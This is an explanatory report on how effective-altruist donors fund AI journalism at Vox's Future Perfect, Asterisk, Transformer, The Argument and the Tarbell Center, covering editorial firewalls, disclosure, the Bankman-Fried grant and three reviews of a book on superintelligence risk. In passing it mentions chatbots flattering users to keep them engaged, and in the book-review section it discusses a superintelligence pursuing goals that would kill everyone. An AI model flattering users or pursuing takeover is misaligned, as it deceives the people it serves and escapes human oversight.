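# Vox's Future Perfect and journalism on AI funded by effective altruist donors

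## How Future Perfect works: a donor-funded section inside Vox

Future Perfect is a section of the US news site Vox. It covers what its writers consider the world's largest problems, including extreme poverty, pandemics, factory farming and the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Vox launched it on 15 October 2018 with money from the Rockefeller Foundation, and other donors have since paid part of its costs. The section takes its outlook from effective altruism, a movement whose donors later put money into several other AI journalism ventures.

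Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good. Some give a fixed share of their income to charity, and some choose their careers based on how much good they can do. After comparing causes, they have focused mostly on global health, farm animal welfare, and catastrophes large enough to threaten all of humanity. The last category includes AI risk, which here means the possibility that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of whole societies, up to human extinction. The movement has become a major funder of work on AI risk.

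In 2018 effective altruists thought the general press covered AI risk far too little. Kelsey Piper, one of the section's first writers, explained why coverage mattered in *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), an episode of a podcast from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. She said a young person who decides to work on AI safety may well end up doing something else if friends and family have only heard of it as a "weird Silicon Valley, apocalypse cult thing". She wanted friends and family to react as they would to someone making organ donation safer. She admitted that the effect was very hard to quantify.

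She also had a commercial explanation for the gap. Readers share articles about the day's politics but mostly don't share careful articles about anything else. Her most-read piece at that point explained why billionaires don't run for president, and Vox ran it on the day of an announcement by Howard Schultz, the former head of Starbucks. A review of the evidence on job-skills programs in poor countries was never going to draw as many readers. A site that depends on advertising will neglect such subjects however much they matter, but donors can pay for that coverage instead. Foundations and wealthy individuals were funding a good deal of American journalism by then. Nieman Lab's *Will Vox’s new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018) put the nonprofit news industry's yearly revenue at almost $350 million.

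### The launch

Rockefeller gave $380,000 over 14 months, or about $27,000 a month. Explaining the grant to Nieman Lab, its spokesperson, Matt Herrick, said that newly wealthy people and organizations were making big bets on ending poverty and that a project examining the results served the public; he did not mention AI.

The effective altruism came from Vox's journalists, not the funder. In *Future Perfect*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in October 2019, Piper recalled that Vox already had the grant, for journalism that would step back from the news cycle, when Dylan Matthews, a Vox correspondent, and Ezra Klein, a co-founder of the site, seized on it. The two had argued about the idea since they worked at the Washington Post. Matthews would ask whether some piece of Senate procedure was really important, and Klein would answer that if they covered what was really important,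 they would write only about malaria. Piper described both men, and herself, as effective altruists.

The money let Vox move Matthews off politics full-time and hire writers, an editor and a social media manager. Matthews, Piper and Abby Higgins wrote for the section at launch, under senior policy editor Elbert Ventura. Byrd Pinkerton produced a weekly podcast, and Sammy Fries coordinated a twice-weekly newsletter. The first day's articles included an interview with Bill Gates and a piece on epidemics by Ron Klain, who had run the Obama administration's response to Ebola. The podcast's second season dealt with philanthropy, including how donors have changed the values of the movements they fund.

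Neither side wanted "effective altruism" in the section's name. Piper said people in the movement feared readers would take every article as the movement's official view, and Vox wanted a journalistic project in which not every article had to pass a test of doing the most good. She conceded that many readers associated the section with the movement anyway.

### How a subject becomes a story

In a newsletter marking the section's first anniversary, Matthews wrote that its founding question was what its writers would cover if their only instruction was to write about the most important things in the world, particularly those that other outlets neglect. The section therefore judges a subject by its importance and neglect more than by whether it is in the news, though a news event can still prompt a story.

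In practice, this followed an ordinary newsroom routine. On most days in early 2019, Piper sent her editor about three ideas, and he picked the one or two he liked best, based partly on what he thought Vox readers would enjoy. She then phoned researchers, wrote, and tried to file before going home, while still trading edits with him on the previous day's story. She published about four pieces a week. Others didn't work out because the facts were more complicated than the idea, and she said she felt little pressure to publish those anyway.

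Story ideas came from new research, the activities of big philanthropists, and places where effective altruists talk to each other. Piper told Wiblin and Harris that she watched the movement's forums and chat groups for things that seemed to confuse people, since those often made good stories. She also thought hiring mattered a great deal. If a newspaper set up an AI department without looking for people with a background in effective altruism, she said, she was not sure she would expect it "to do anything good".

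That remark bears on who steers the coverage. A funder who shares the movement's priorities doesn't need to suggest stories to writers who already hold them and read the same forums. Vox made the decisive choices, about the theme and the staff, while a foundation with no particular tie to the movement was paying.

### What the donors may do, and what their money changes

Newsrooms that take grants usually promise an editorial firewall, a rule that funders may not choose, preview or change what the newsroom publishes. Vox (2026) states in its ethics guidelines that it accepts money from grantmaking organizations and individuals and that this support does not affect its editorial independence. Piper said Rockefeller had given the section very little editorial direction. Matthews later wrote that the section owns its content and keeps editorial independence under all its grants.

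A firewall of this kind covers the articles, but donors can still choose which projects to pay for, and some of the section's grants have been for particular projects. In 2019 Piper said the section would probably refuse direct funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's core organizations, or from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. She thought that if either funded the section, readers might not believe the writers felt free to say what they thought, and the writers might not feel free either.

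The second safeguard is disclosure, which means telling readers, in the article or beside it, about a financial tie that bears on the story. Future Perfect's *Want to help animals?* (2025) relays the yearly list of recommended charities from Animal Charity Evaluators, a nonprofit that does for animal causes roughly what the better-known GiveWell does for global health. Near the top, the article discloses in brackets that the same nonprofit has helped fund some of the section's work since 2020. The tie is close because the donor is both the subject of the article and the authority it relies on, which looks like the kind of tie Piper had been wary of in 2019. The disclosure at least lets readers see the tie and discount the article accordingly.

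The grants mainly freed Future Perfect's writers from the traffic targets that many Vox departments had. Vox kept the advertising income from the section's articles, but the section did not depend on it to survive. Writers still cared about being read, and readership varied enormously by subject. Articles on global health rarely reached beyond a loyal core of about 10,000 people, while Piper's article on the backlash against plant-based meat reached 2.5 million in a few days.

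She said AI did "pretty well". Asked what would have happened without grants, she said Vox had planned to keep the writers but would probably have moved them toward subjects that drew readers, such as AI and plant-based meat. If she was right, the grants in those years protected articles about malaria and cash transfers more than articles about AI. Vox would have had a commercial reason to run the AI articles anyway, at least once the section had shown that people would read them.

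Piper acknowledged the limits of her evidence. Her only hard number was the roughly $250,000 in 2018 donations that donors credited to Vox when they told GiveWell why they had given. The section had existed for less than three months of that year, and she did not claim the whole sum for it, although most donations arrive in November and December. She called other benefits speculative, such as getting millions of people to think about the far future, and expected some of them to come to nothing. She doubted that a single 2,000-word article changes anyone's understanding of a complicated idea. With three writers, the section also left many stories in its field uncovered.

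Another worry was that, because Vox has a liberal reputation, causes that readers encountered only there might start to look liberal. Piper was not very concerned about this at first, and wanted outlets with other political leanings to cover the same subjects. When Wiblin pointed out that animal welfare is not a partisan issue in Britain, she conceded that it would be unfortunate if Vox had helped make it one in the United States.

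### Writing about AI

The section's early AI coverage consisted of long explanations of why anyone should worry about AI and shorter reports on technical advances written with that worry in mind. The best-known explanation, Piper's *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (2018), is organized as nine questions a newcomer might ask. Piper started with what AI could already do in game playing, image generation and translation, and the prospect that it would surpass people in many more fields. She then explained that AI is difficult to control because systems that learn from huge amounts of data find solutions their makers did not expect, so their behavior gets harder to predict as they grow more capable. Finally, she raised recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, a process that could become too fast for people to oversee.

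Piper mentioned doubters within the first few paragraphs. Some researchers, she wrote, thought advanced AI so distant that there was no point in thinking about it yet, and others feared that hype about the field's power might kill it prematurely. She added that people who accept the danger disagree about what to do. This summary is fair but limited, because the doubts in it concern timing and tactics more than the argument itself. As its title indicates, the article is an advocate's explanation, though it acknowledges the opposition.

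The central claim of *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* is stronger in one copy than in another. The stronger version is that carelessly deployed AI "could end all life on earth", and the weaker is that it could permanently cut off human civilization from a good future. The weaker version is easier to defend, and it also covers outcomes in which people survive.

The section also took the habit of making public predictions from effective altruism. In another piece that winter, Piper published 16 predictions for 2019, on subjects from Donald Trump's possible impeachment to progress in AI, so that readers could check her record. She did not expect it to look especially good. She argued that journalists who want the public to believe them about the future should first show how often they are right. That is a reasonable demand of anyone writing about AI risk, where so much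 depends on forecasts.

She was less sure that publicity for AI risk was good. In the 2019 talk she described two stories a reader might take away. The simple one is that technology companies will probably do something stupid and governments should regulate them first. The complicated one is that anybody who builds advanced AI, whether a company, a government or a nonprofit, will run into technical problems so hard that even seemingly conservative rules might not prevent a bad result. If popular articles spread the simple story and the complicated one is true, the coverage could use up public goodwill on the wrong remedy. She therefore asked effective altruists to email her when an article seemed to do harm. That brought in expert criticism, though from people who mostly shared her starting point.

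### New donors, and the Bankman-Fried grant

Rockefeller did not renew its funding. Piper said it was not unhappy, but the project had been a stretch from its usual giving. James McClave, an individual donor, supported the section in 2020, Animal Charity Evaluators began giving that year, and the BEMC Foundation gave from 2021 to 2023. The section grew with this funding. *Vox's Future Perfect is hiring* (Piper, 2021) advertised three full-time, one-year fellowships open to people with no background in journalism. The main qualification was a commitment to understanding and improving the world, seen through "the EA lens". By August 2022 the team had nine people.

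That same month the section won a $200,000 grant from Building a Stronger Future, the family foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried and his brother Gabe. Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and was among the most prominent effective altruists. According to Mediaite's *Vox Media to Return Most of Grant*, the money was for reporting on "technological and innovation bottlenecks that hamper human progress", due in 2023. FTX collapsed in November 2022, after billions of dollars in customer deposits had gone to Bankman-Fried's hedge fund, Alameda Research.

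Piper had interviewed Bankman-Fried in May for a profile. On 13 November she sent him a message on Twitter, not expecting a reply, since people under federal investigation seldom give one. He answered at length, and within a day she published the exchange as *Sam Bankman-Fried tries to explain himself*, disclosing the foundation's grant. He was crude about regulators and described the loss of the money as a series of steps that had each seemed reasonable until he added them up. When Piper asked whether his talk of ethics had been mostly a front, he agreed. Readers have argued ever since over whether he meant all of his professed beliefs or only his earlier claim that there are lines one must not cross for the greater good. Piper wrote that much of what he said had appalled her.

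Bankman-Fried then complained that a friend had published messages he had not meant to be public. The quarrel moved to an online forum for effective altruists, in a thread titled *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF*. Several commenters found Piper's chatty tone manipulative and thought she should have asked his permission. Another thought she had been too friendly to him in order to get access. Piper replied that they were not friends, that he knew the rules from years of interviews, and that he had answered, without objecting, an email from her Vox account saying she was writing about the conversation. On the idea that one effective altruist might go easy on another, she wrote, "It is not my job to protect EA". She admitted taking less care with him than with most people, because ten billion dollars was missing.

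Matthews criticized effective altruism in Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (December 2022). He called the movement's culture "deeply immature and myopic" and asked for much stronger guardrails, but he also argued that the movement had saved lives and that this was no time to give up on it. He disclosed the amount of the grant and reported that the project was on pause before discussing how crypto money had drawn in both the movement and his own section. The staff were still debating what to do with the money, since returning it might not get it to the victims.

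A few days later, a Vox spokesperson told Defector for its article *Sam Bankman-Fried Is Where Media Patronage Was Always Headed* that the section had spent $14,000 before the news broke and intended to turn over the balance "if and when" somebody created a restitution fund. (Mediaite's version says the $14,000 was "suspended", almost certainly a slip for "expended".) The balance was $186,000, and it is unclear whether Vox ever paid it. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom with a much larger grant from the same foundation, returned its money through the FTX debtors, the body that collects the company's remaining assets for its creditors.

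The episode is decent evidence that the section's writers would expose a donor and criticize their own movement. It is weaker evidence of independence than it may seem, because by mid-November Bankman-Fried had no money left to give or withhold, and every large newspaper was already pursuing the story. Tough reporting on a solvent donor would be a harder test. The spring and summer of 2022 matter more, because Piper was then working on her profile and the foundation was about to make its award. Nothing in the public record suggests that the money softened anything she wrote, but the section's reporters, like most others, did not find the fraud.

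An outlet can also cover a donor critically and still fail to disclose his funding. The Intercept, another news site, had received $500,000 from the foundation, and by its own account its coverage of Bankman-Fried's politics was critical throughout. On 11 November, it nevertheless ran an article that mentioned him without disclosing the grant, an omission it later called a mistake. Defector disliked Matthews's article but did not think Bankman-Fried had bought anyone's loyalty. It objected that newsrooms had come to depend on very rich people at all, which it said meant that some newsrooms would eventually be holding stolen money.

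### Under a new owner

Piper has since left for The Argument, another publication, and Vox has changed hands. In May 2026 James Murdoch's company Lupa Systems agreed to buy Vox, New York Magazine and a podcast network, which together made up about half of the old Vox Media. Fortune (2026), citing a New York Times report, put the price at more than $300 million. Lupa Systems has completed the purchase and said in its announcement that Vox has tens of thousands of paying members. The ethics guidelines of July 2026 still allow philanthropic grants on the stated condition of editorial independence.

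## Asterisk, Transformer and the later work of Future Perfect writers

Future Perfect's donors pay for part of an existing newsroom at Vox, which supplied the editor, the ethics guidelines and other income. Since 2022, donors from the same circles have also paid for whole publications. The two main examples are Asterisk, a magazine, and Transformer, which covers the politics of AI. These publications have to hire their own editors and write their own rules, and they have no parent company with other income to take on their staff if the main donor leaves. Several Future Perfect writers have meanwhile gone to work for organizations that the same donors run or support.

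### Asterisk

Clara Collier announced Asterisk in May 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. *Introducing Asterisk* (Collier, 2022) described a quarterly journal for people who care about improving the world but don't follow the movement's debates. Collier expected most articles to deal with the movement's usual causes, though she cared less about the topics than about showing an "EA-ish" way of thinking. She ruled out "movement evangelism" and reports on the movement's internal affairs. In reply to a reader's question, she said she would choose the articles herself and consult colleagues and experts where appropriate.

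The first issue came out that November. One of Collier's sample questions had been why oral rehydration therapy, a very simple treatment for dehydration, arrived only in the 1960s. The magazine later published an article about it, and Piper linked to the article on the forum in March 2023, according to the EA Forum's *Asterisk* (2022) page.

Open Philanthropy gave $730,000 to "incubate and launch" *Asterisk* in January 2022, four months before the announcement. Open Philanthropy (2023) then recommended another $937,231, and Open Philanthropy's *Obelus — Asterisk* (2024) page lists a third grant of $1,134,769. The three grants total about $2.8 million. The funder classed the first two as growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks. A magazine can do that without evangelism if its articles attract curious readers. One forum user, Erin Braid, ordered the first issue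 for parents and parents-in-law as an introduction to ideas close to effective altruism.

Asterisk was not yet a legal entity, so its early money went to Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, under an arrangement called fiscal sponsorship. Collier later explained on the forum that Effective Ventures held Asterisk's funds and did its accounting, and that she reported to the charity's chief executive. She said she had full control over the magazine and could take the funds with her when it became independent.

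In 2019 Piper thought that money from the Centre for Effective Altruism or Open Philanthropy might make readers doubt Future Perfect's writers. Asterisk started with its payroll at the Centre and its funding from Open Philanthropy. There is no public sign that either organization interfered with an article, but a reader who shared Piper's worry would have had more reason for it at Asterisk than at Vox.

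Asterisk became independent in 2024 under a new nonprofit called Obelus. It earned $12,501 that year from sales of printed copies, about 1% of its income, and received $1,241,829 in contributions, according to its tax filing, republished by the site Siviq. The public version of the filing omits donors' names, but if Open Philanthropy paid its whole 2024 grant that year, it supplied about nine-tenths of the contributions.

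Obelus spent $542,823 and ended the year with $724,900 in net assets, enough to last more than a year at that rate. Collier was the chief executive and the only voting member of the board, which made decisions informally and did not consistently keep minutes. She therefore had unusual freedom from a publisher or board and very few people whose job was to question her, so the main constraint on her was the need to get the next grant.

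Asterisk is now more stable. According to its *About* page, the magazine publishes four themed print issues a year and a blog, and sells copies in bookstores and newsstands across the United States. Subscriptions, donors and a Coefficient Giving grant pay for it. The editors promise to disclose the relationship in any story that mentions a funder. They now call it "the little magazine of the San Francisco Bay Area", and the words "effective altruism" do not appear on the page.

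AI is one of many subjects Asterisk covers. The autumn 2025 issue had articles on African cities, census data and vaccine manufacturing, as well as one by Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, researchers at Anthropic, on what happens when copies of the company's model Claude talk to each other. The conversations often drift into meditative bliss, probably because training has amplified the model's friendliness. Few outsiders could have written that article, but Bowman and Fish were describing their employer's product. In the same issue, Ozy Brennan examined how the Bay Area's rationalists, a community that overlaps heavily with effective altruism, can give rise to harmful, cult-like groups. The magazine's fifteenth issue is about work, and the editors open Asterisk's *All Work and No Play* (2026) with the claim that AI will take the reader's job.

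### Transformer

Shakeel Hashim wrote for The Economist and later ran communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism. For about a year he sent a private weekly summary of AI news to hundreds of people in government, universities and nonprofits, and in 2024 he made it public as Transformer. Its first articles included pieces on Meta's AI lobbyists and safety-minded employees leaving OpenAI.

In his launch post he called Transformer "unashamedly opinionated", like The Economist, and said that AI is a very big deal, that governments need to regulate it, and that the powerful people involved need more scrutiny. He also disclosed that he was a journalist-in-residence at the Tarbell Fellowship, a training program for AI reporters that Open Philanthropy partly funded, and that he had advised many AI safety organizations on communications. He said neither funder controlled what he wrote but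 acknowledged, as few statements of editorial independence do, that "the potential for bias is there".

In 2025 Hashim turned the newsletter into a publication with a staff. Transformer hired Jasper Jackson from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism as managing editor and Celia Ford as a reporter, and Jamie Condliffe, a former New York Times editor, took charge of a new section for outside opinion. Early features included Jonathan Stein's report on whether chips could reveal their location, which would make smuggling harder, and James Ball's article on the debate over AI's environmental impact, a debate Hashim called often misguided. The Tarbell Center publishes Transformer.

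Transformer had no parent newsroom to borrow rules from, so its staff had to write their own. *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) starts with the publication's core views. The editors believe there is a "non-negligible" chance that society is close to developing transformative AI, meaning tools with unprecedented capabilities that will radically reshape society. They also believe such tools could pose society-wide risks. They don't claim to know how likely this is or when it might happen. They cover AI "through that lens" and invite disagreement on everything else.

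Transformer's editors name Coefficient Giving as its main funder. Funders have no part in choosing or reviewing stories, and the editors promise a disclosure whenever Transformer reports on a funder or interviews someone who works for one. Transformer takes no advertising or sponsorship. Staff may own broad index funds, but not funds that specialize in AI or individual stocks in companies they cover. A reporter whose spouse works at an AI company may not cover that company directly. Freelancers only have to tell their editor about possible conflicts.

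These rules are stricter about AI companies than about AI safety nonprofits. Coefficient Giving funds many of these nonprofits, but the rule does not require a reporter who quotes one to disclose this, because the reporter is not reporting on a funder. The editors also do not disclose friendships, which is normal newsroom practice but matters more in a field where many people have worked for the same few organizations. According to Transformer, Hashim is on the leadership team of the Tarbell Center, and the publication is editorially independent of the center.

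Transformer's view of the world is easy to see in *AI populism's safety problem*, which Hashim wrote in spring 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to ban new data centers until Congress passed laws making AI safe, sharing its economic gains and keeping electricity prices down. Hashim thought the bill was badly designed, even though its sponsors presented it as a pause for the safety of humanity. It left "safe" and "effective" undefined, and it had no plan for an international treaty, without which development could move to countries with even fewer rules.

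Hashim was more interested in the coalition behind the bill. He argued that environmental and labor groups have more members and bigger lobbies than people worried about extinction, so they would win whenever their aims conflicted. Sanders had talked about extinction at length when he announced the bill, but Ocasio-Cortez had not. Still, Hashim concluded that populism might be the only way to get concerns about extinction heard, provided someone could build a coalition that cared about both near-term and catastrophic harms.

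The article judges tactics independently but takes the goal for granted. An energy reporter might have asked first what the bill would do to power prices. The same edition linked to Ford's feature on the dangers of letting AI systems do the research meant to keep AI under control, a subject few general newspapers would assign. It also reported that OpenAI had bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show whose staff would report to OpenAI executive Chris Lehane. Hashim noted that this raised questions about the show's promised independence. Transformer's readers have to trust a similar promise, though its publisher does not sell AI.

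### Where Future Perfect's writers went

Ford, a former Future Perfect fellow, was the first link between Transformer and Vox. Piper left for The Argument, a publication that Jerusalem Demsas, formerly of The Atlantic, launched in August 2025. Its *The Team* page lists Piper as a staff writer on AI, technology, science and politics. The publication describes its purpose as making a "positive, combative case for liberalism". Unlike Transformer, it sells subscriptions. It also has investors. *The left gets a new publication* (Tani, 2025) reported that it had raised about $4 million at a valuation of $20 million.

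Open Philanthropy was one of those investors. It put in $1 million in June 2025, two months before the launch, with the stated purpose of supporting journalism on "abundance, progress, and economic growth", according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Open Philanthropy told its newsletter subscribers, "We are an investor," though people often call the money a grant. If the $1 million was part of the $4 million that Tani reported, it made up about a quarter of the round.

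The stated purpose does not include AI, but the Examiner pointed out that The Argument had since run articles on suing AI companies and on ChatGPT's effect on learning. Those articles are suggestive at most, because a new outlet that hires Piper will publish articles about AI whoever funds it. But money invested in a small company helps pay for everything its staff write, so the stated purpose doesn't settle what the investment supported.

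Dylan Matthews, who helped start Future Perfect, left Vox to work for the funder itself. Roush (2025), in *Vox senior correspondent Matthews is departing*, reported on 28 October that he was going to Open Philanthropy, which had become Coefficient Giving by the time he started in December 2025. Coefficient Giving's *Dylan Matthews* page lists him as associate program officer for Abundance & Growth, a fund that Open Philanthropy launched in March 2025 with $120 million. He works on grants across the fund's topics. Coefficient Giving describes the fund's aim as speeding up economic growth and technological progress by removing needless constraints, such as paperwork that burdens researchers and environmental reviews that delay construction.

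The investment in The Argument fits that description closely. Matthews cannot have approved it as a program officer, because he was still at Vox in June 2025 and for months afterwards. But any further funding for The Argument on the same grounds would fall within his current field, and Piper, his colleague at Vox for years, is on its staff. Coefficient Giving has also brought its work on growth and AI closer together by appointing Caleb Watney in July 2026 to lead both its US AI policy work and the Abundance & Growth Fund (Coefficient Giving, 2026).

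Bryan Walsh followed in August 2026, becoming a senior editor and writer at Coefficient Giving, as Roush (2026) reported in *Walsh departs Vox for Coefficient Giving*. Walsh was part of Future Perfect and had covered AI among other subjects. Two of the section's senior journalists had now joined the same grantmaker within a year. Their moves show that a grantmaker can be a likely next employer for someone on this beat, which no rule about reviewing drafts addresses. They don't show that anyone wrote differently while at Vox, since journalists commonly leave for foundations, often for better pay and job security.

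### Three reviews of one book

Asterisk, The Argument and Transformer all reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. Open Philanthropy had funded all three publications by then, Transformer through Tarbell. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and did more than anyone to start the field of AI safety. The book argues that a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people at everything, would kill everyone, and that the world must therefore ban it.

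Collier's *More Was Possible* criticized the reasoning most harshly. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that humanity will get only one chance to make a superintelligence safe, since today's systems are too different to learn from. Collier replied that this depends on fast takeoff, the idea that AI will jump from below human ability to far above it. If progress is continuous, even if quick, researchers can study each generation of systems and correct their mistakes. She found only two sentences on fast takeoff in the introduction and no real defense of it anywhere.

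Collier's second objection concerned evidence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* emphasizes that companies train modern AI instead of designing it by hand, and so can't simply write human values into it. But Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would design AI by hand. Collier reasoned that the conclusion therefore doesn't rest on facts about modern training. She also noted that these systems learn from human writing and that their failures so far have had familiar causes. For example, chatbots flatter users because flattery keeps people engaged and makes money.

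Yudkowsky answered an earlier version by saying that his case does not need fast takeoff. A longtime Asterisk reader who was disappointed in the review posted a longer reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum. The defense of the review in the comments was that gradual progress might make things turn out fine and that the book had not dealt with this possibility. The disagreement then narrowed to whether gradual progress gives people more than one try. Practice on weaker systems helps only if the lessons still hold for the first system strong enough to take over. Collier's review exposes a gap in the book, but it does not establish that the lessons will hold.

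Piper agreed with about half of the book. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, she accepted that people could not contain a true superintelligence, and compared their plans for doing so to five-year-olds plotting against their parents. She thought the authors had failed to show that a superintelligence must have long-term goals of its own, since companies might instead build something more like a much better ChatGPT. She also found the book maddening to read, so the Examiner somewhat overstated her approval when it called the review "positive". Yet she ended by calling for a ban on building superintelligence. She disclosed that she knows and likes Yudkowsky.

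The reviewer in Transformer's *Book Review* found the core arguments "fairly intuitive" and complained mostly about the prose, but also faulted the book for not explaining why an AI with different goals would necessarily exterminate people. The reviewer mainly regretted that such a badly written book would not work as a warning. Collier had rejected that standard, saying she cared less about whether the book raised awareness than about whether its arguments were sound.

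Money from one funder thus reached three publications that gave quite different verdicts, and the sharpest criticism appeared in the one that most visibly depended on that money. However, Collier counts herself among the people who seriously worry about superintelligent AI, and the other two reviewers plainly share that worry. A reader of all three reviews would have learned a great deal about how AI might become dangerous, but much less about why some researchers think the worry is misplaced.

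### Readers and reputation

Specialist publications can go into this much depth because they choose their readers. Collier could spend most of a long review on takeoff speeds, whereas Piper's 2018 explanation for Vox had to start with what AI is. But specialist publications also have smaller audiences. A popular Vox article could reach millions of readers, while Hashim spoke of "thousands" of subscribers at Transformer's relaunch, and Asterisk's print sales in 2024 would not have covered one editor's salary. The small number may not matter much for Transformer, which aims to reach people who make decisions about AI. A few hundred of them could be more valuable to it than a million other readers. Asterisk and The Argument want a broader public. When The Argument published Piper's review behind a paywall, one reader complained that it was the version of the argument they would most like to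 send to skeptical friends, and the publication made it free.

When a publication states its point of view, readers can allow for it. Transformer's standards make its views clear, while a Vox reader may open a Future Perfect article without knowing that the section has a philosophy. This openness has not won over critics. The Examiner, a conservative outlet, included the investment in The Argument in an article about donors who are skeptical of AI. The Nation (2025), on the left, described The Argument's backers as "billionaires and the rationalist thinkers who love them" and called Piper's Future Perfect columns "tech-boosting".

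The two complaints can't both be right about Piper's work, but they show how readily people judge such outlets by their funders. Piper's move also gives her AI reporting a political label, since it now appears in a magazine whose declared purpose is to argue for liberalism.

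## How the Tarbell Center pays for AI reporting

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, mostly supports journalism published elsewhere. It trains reporters, pays them while they write for outlets such as Time and Bloomberg, and has recently begun funding the outlets themselves. Many readers of the resulting articles will never have heard of the center or of effective altruism.

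Cillian Crosson founded the Tarbell Center in 2022 as a fellowship for new AI reporters, after going through Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start nonprofits. The fellowship was part of Training for Good, an effective altruist charity that Crosson had co-founded. Tarbell first took donations through a charitable trust in Maryland, according to an early fundraising page titled *Tarbell*. It is now an independent charity with a staff of about 12. Crosson named it after Ida Tarbell, whose investigation of Standard Oil helped lead to the monopoly's breakup.

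### The case for paying reporters

Shakeel Hashim ran Tarbell's grants before he turned Transformer into a full publication. He explained the shortage of AI coverage in *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, an interview with Daniel Filan shortly before the 2024 US election. He said there was already more coverage than he would have expected a couple of years earlier, mostly in technology publications, and that several national newspapers had hired AI reporters. But those reporters told him they could not cover everything they wanted to. He mainly blamed the poor finances of journalism, but also said AI was changing faster than editors could build a team to follow it.

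Hashim's other explanation was that many AI researchers thought systems able to do nearly everything a person can might arrive soon, and most journalists didn't believe it. He called their skepticism "very justified", because technologists have so often promised to change the world. But he still wanted reporters to treat the idea as a hypothesis and ask what it would mean for the economy or politics. Instead, he said, they tended to profile the believers as interesting people with a strange belief, then forget the belief when they covered anything else.

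The Tarbell Center tells donors on its fundraising page that short-staffed technology desks report on new models and funding deals but neglect lobbying, technical research and Chinese policy. It also argues that where there is no regulation, reporters can check whether companies keep their voluntary safety promises. It blames poor coverage partly on journalists' skepticism about transformative AI, which it attributes largely to their not having studied the evidence.

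An editor can accept the argument about money without having any opinion on AI. To accept the argument about skepticism, the editor must also believe that a common view among reporters comes from a gap in their knowledge. Progress since 2024 has made it harder to dismiss powerful AI as marketing, but people still disagree about how dangerous such systems will be. The center says it wants every major newsroom to have a team with a deep understanding of "societal-scale risks", a goal which assumes that the risks are real enough to justify such a team.

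### A fellow's year

Applications for the Tarbell fellowship starting in June 2027 closed on 22 November 2026. According to the program page, Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, applicants then take a work test in December and January, interview with Tarbell, and interview with newsrooms in February and March. Fellows must therefore satisfy both Tarbell and the editor who will be responsible for their work. Most must also already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Hong Kong, since sponsored visas are uncommon.

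Tarbell told the Washington Examiner that its fellows' reporting is independent and comes from a wide range of perspectives, and it promises on its website to judge applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". But on the Effective Altruism Forum, it described the ideal applicant for 2025 as someone "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence", and called journalism a neglected career among people who want to reduce those risks. For 2026, it asked for people "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence", which could also describe people who are optimistic about AI.

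The older wording is good evidence of what Tarbell was looking for in 2025, though it doesn't show whom Tarbell chose. It matters because a funder can influence coverage by choosing which people and subjects to fund, without interfering in any article.

Fellows begin with a full-time remote course in AI and journalism, with guest lectures and graded assignments. The course took ten weeks in 2026 and will take about nine in 2027. They then attend a week-long summit with workshops and speakers. Hashim told Filan that the fellowship introduces reporters to experts they might not otherwise meet and can later call as sources. These introductions help new reporters, but also give Tarbell some influence over whom they think to quote.

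The newsroom placement runs from September to May. Tarbell pays the fellow, and the host newsroom's editors assign and edit the stories. Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that The Verge treated its fellows largely as junior employees. People familiar with the placements at Bloomberg, NBC News and The Verge's parent company, none of whom would speak on the record, told him that fellows answered to the outlet's editors. Tani's employer, Semafor, ended its agreement with a Tarbell fellow after several weeks and published none of the fellow's work.

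Pay has risen quickly:

| Fellowship starting in | Standard pay | Senior pay | Experience for senior pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | up to $50,000 | none advertised | – |
| 2026 | $60,000–$80,000 | $90,000–$110,000 | 5 years |
| 2027 | $75,000–$120,000 | $115,000–$135,000 | 7 years |

The program has also grown, from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, with 20 planned for 2026. Hosts in 2025 ranged from Time, the Los Angeles Times and the South China Morning Post to small specialist publications such as ChinaTalk and Understanding AI. Tarbell now also lists NPR, CBS News, USA Today, CNBC and Scientific American as partners. A free full-time reporter may be a large part of a small newsletter's staff, while a national broadcaster gains proportionally less but has a far bigger audience.

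Fellows need a new source of income when their placements end in May. By September 2025, 42% of those who had completed a full-time fellowship had found journalism jobs at what Tarbell calls leading outlets. Others were freelancing, had left journalism, or had stayed with their hosts for another year at Tarbell's expense. The percentage is based on very few people, because Tarbell had arranged only 25 placements by then and some of those fellows were just starting. The extensions help the reporters, but it is unclear whether the newsrooms would have paid for the jobs themselves.

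### Residencies and reporting grants

Residencies give experienced journalists time to learn about AI or pursue a long project. Nathaniel Popper, a former New York Times technology correspondent, spent six months studying AI and then became an editor at Bloomberg. Yi-Ling Liu, formerly China editor at Rest of World, has used a residency to cover Chinese AI. Tarbell hoped to support eight residents a year by 2027.

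Reporting grants pay for individual projects. They went up to $15,000 in 2025, and Roush (2026) gave the new range as $1,000 to $20,000 in *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications*. The money can cover any reporting cost, including the journalist's own time, and freelancers and staff reporters anywhere in the world can apply. They don't need an outlet when they apply, but Tarbell won't release the money until an editor has sent a letter of interest, according to *Tarbell AI Reporting Grants*, a listing from GFMD, a network of media development groups.

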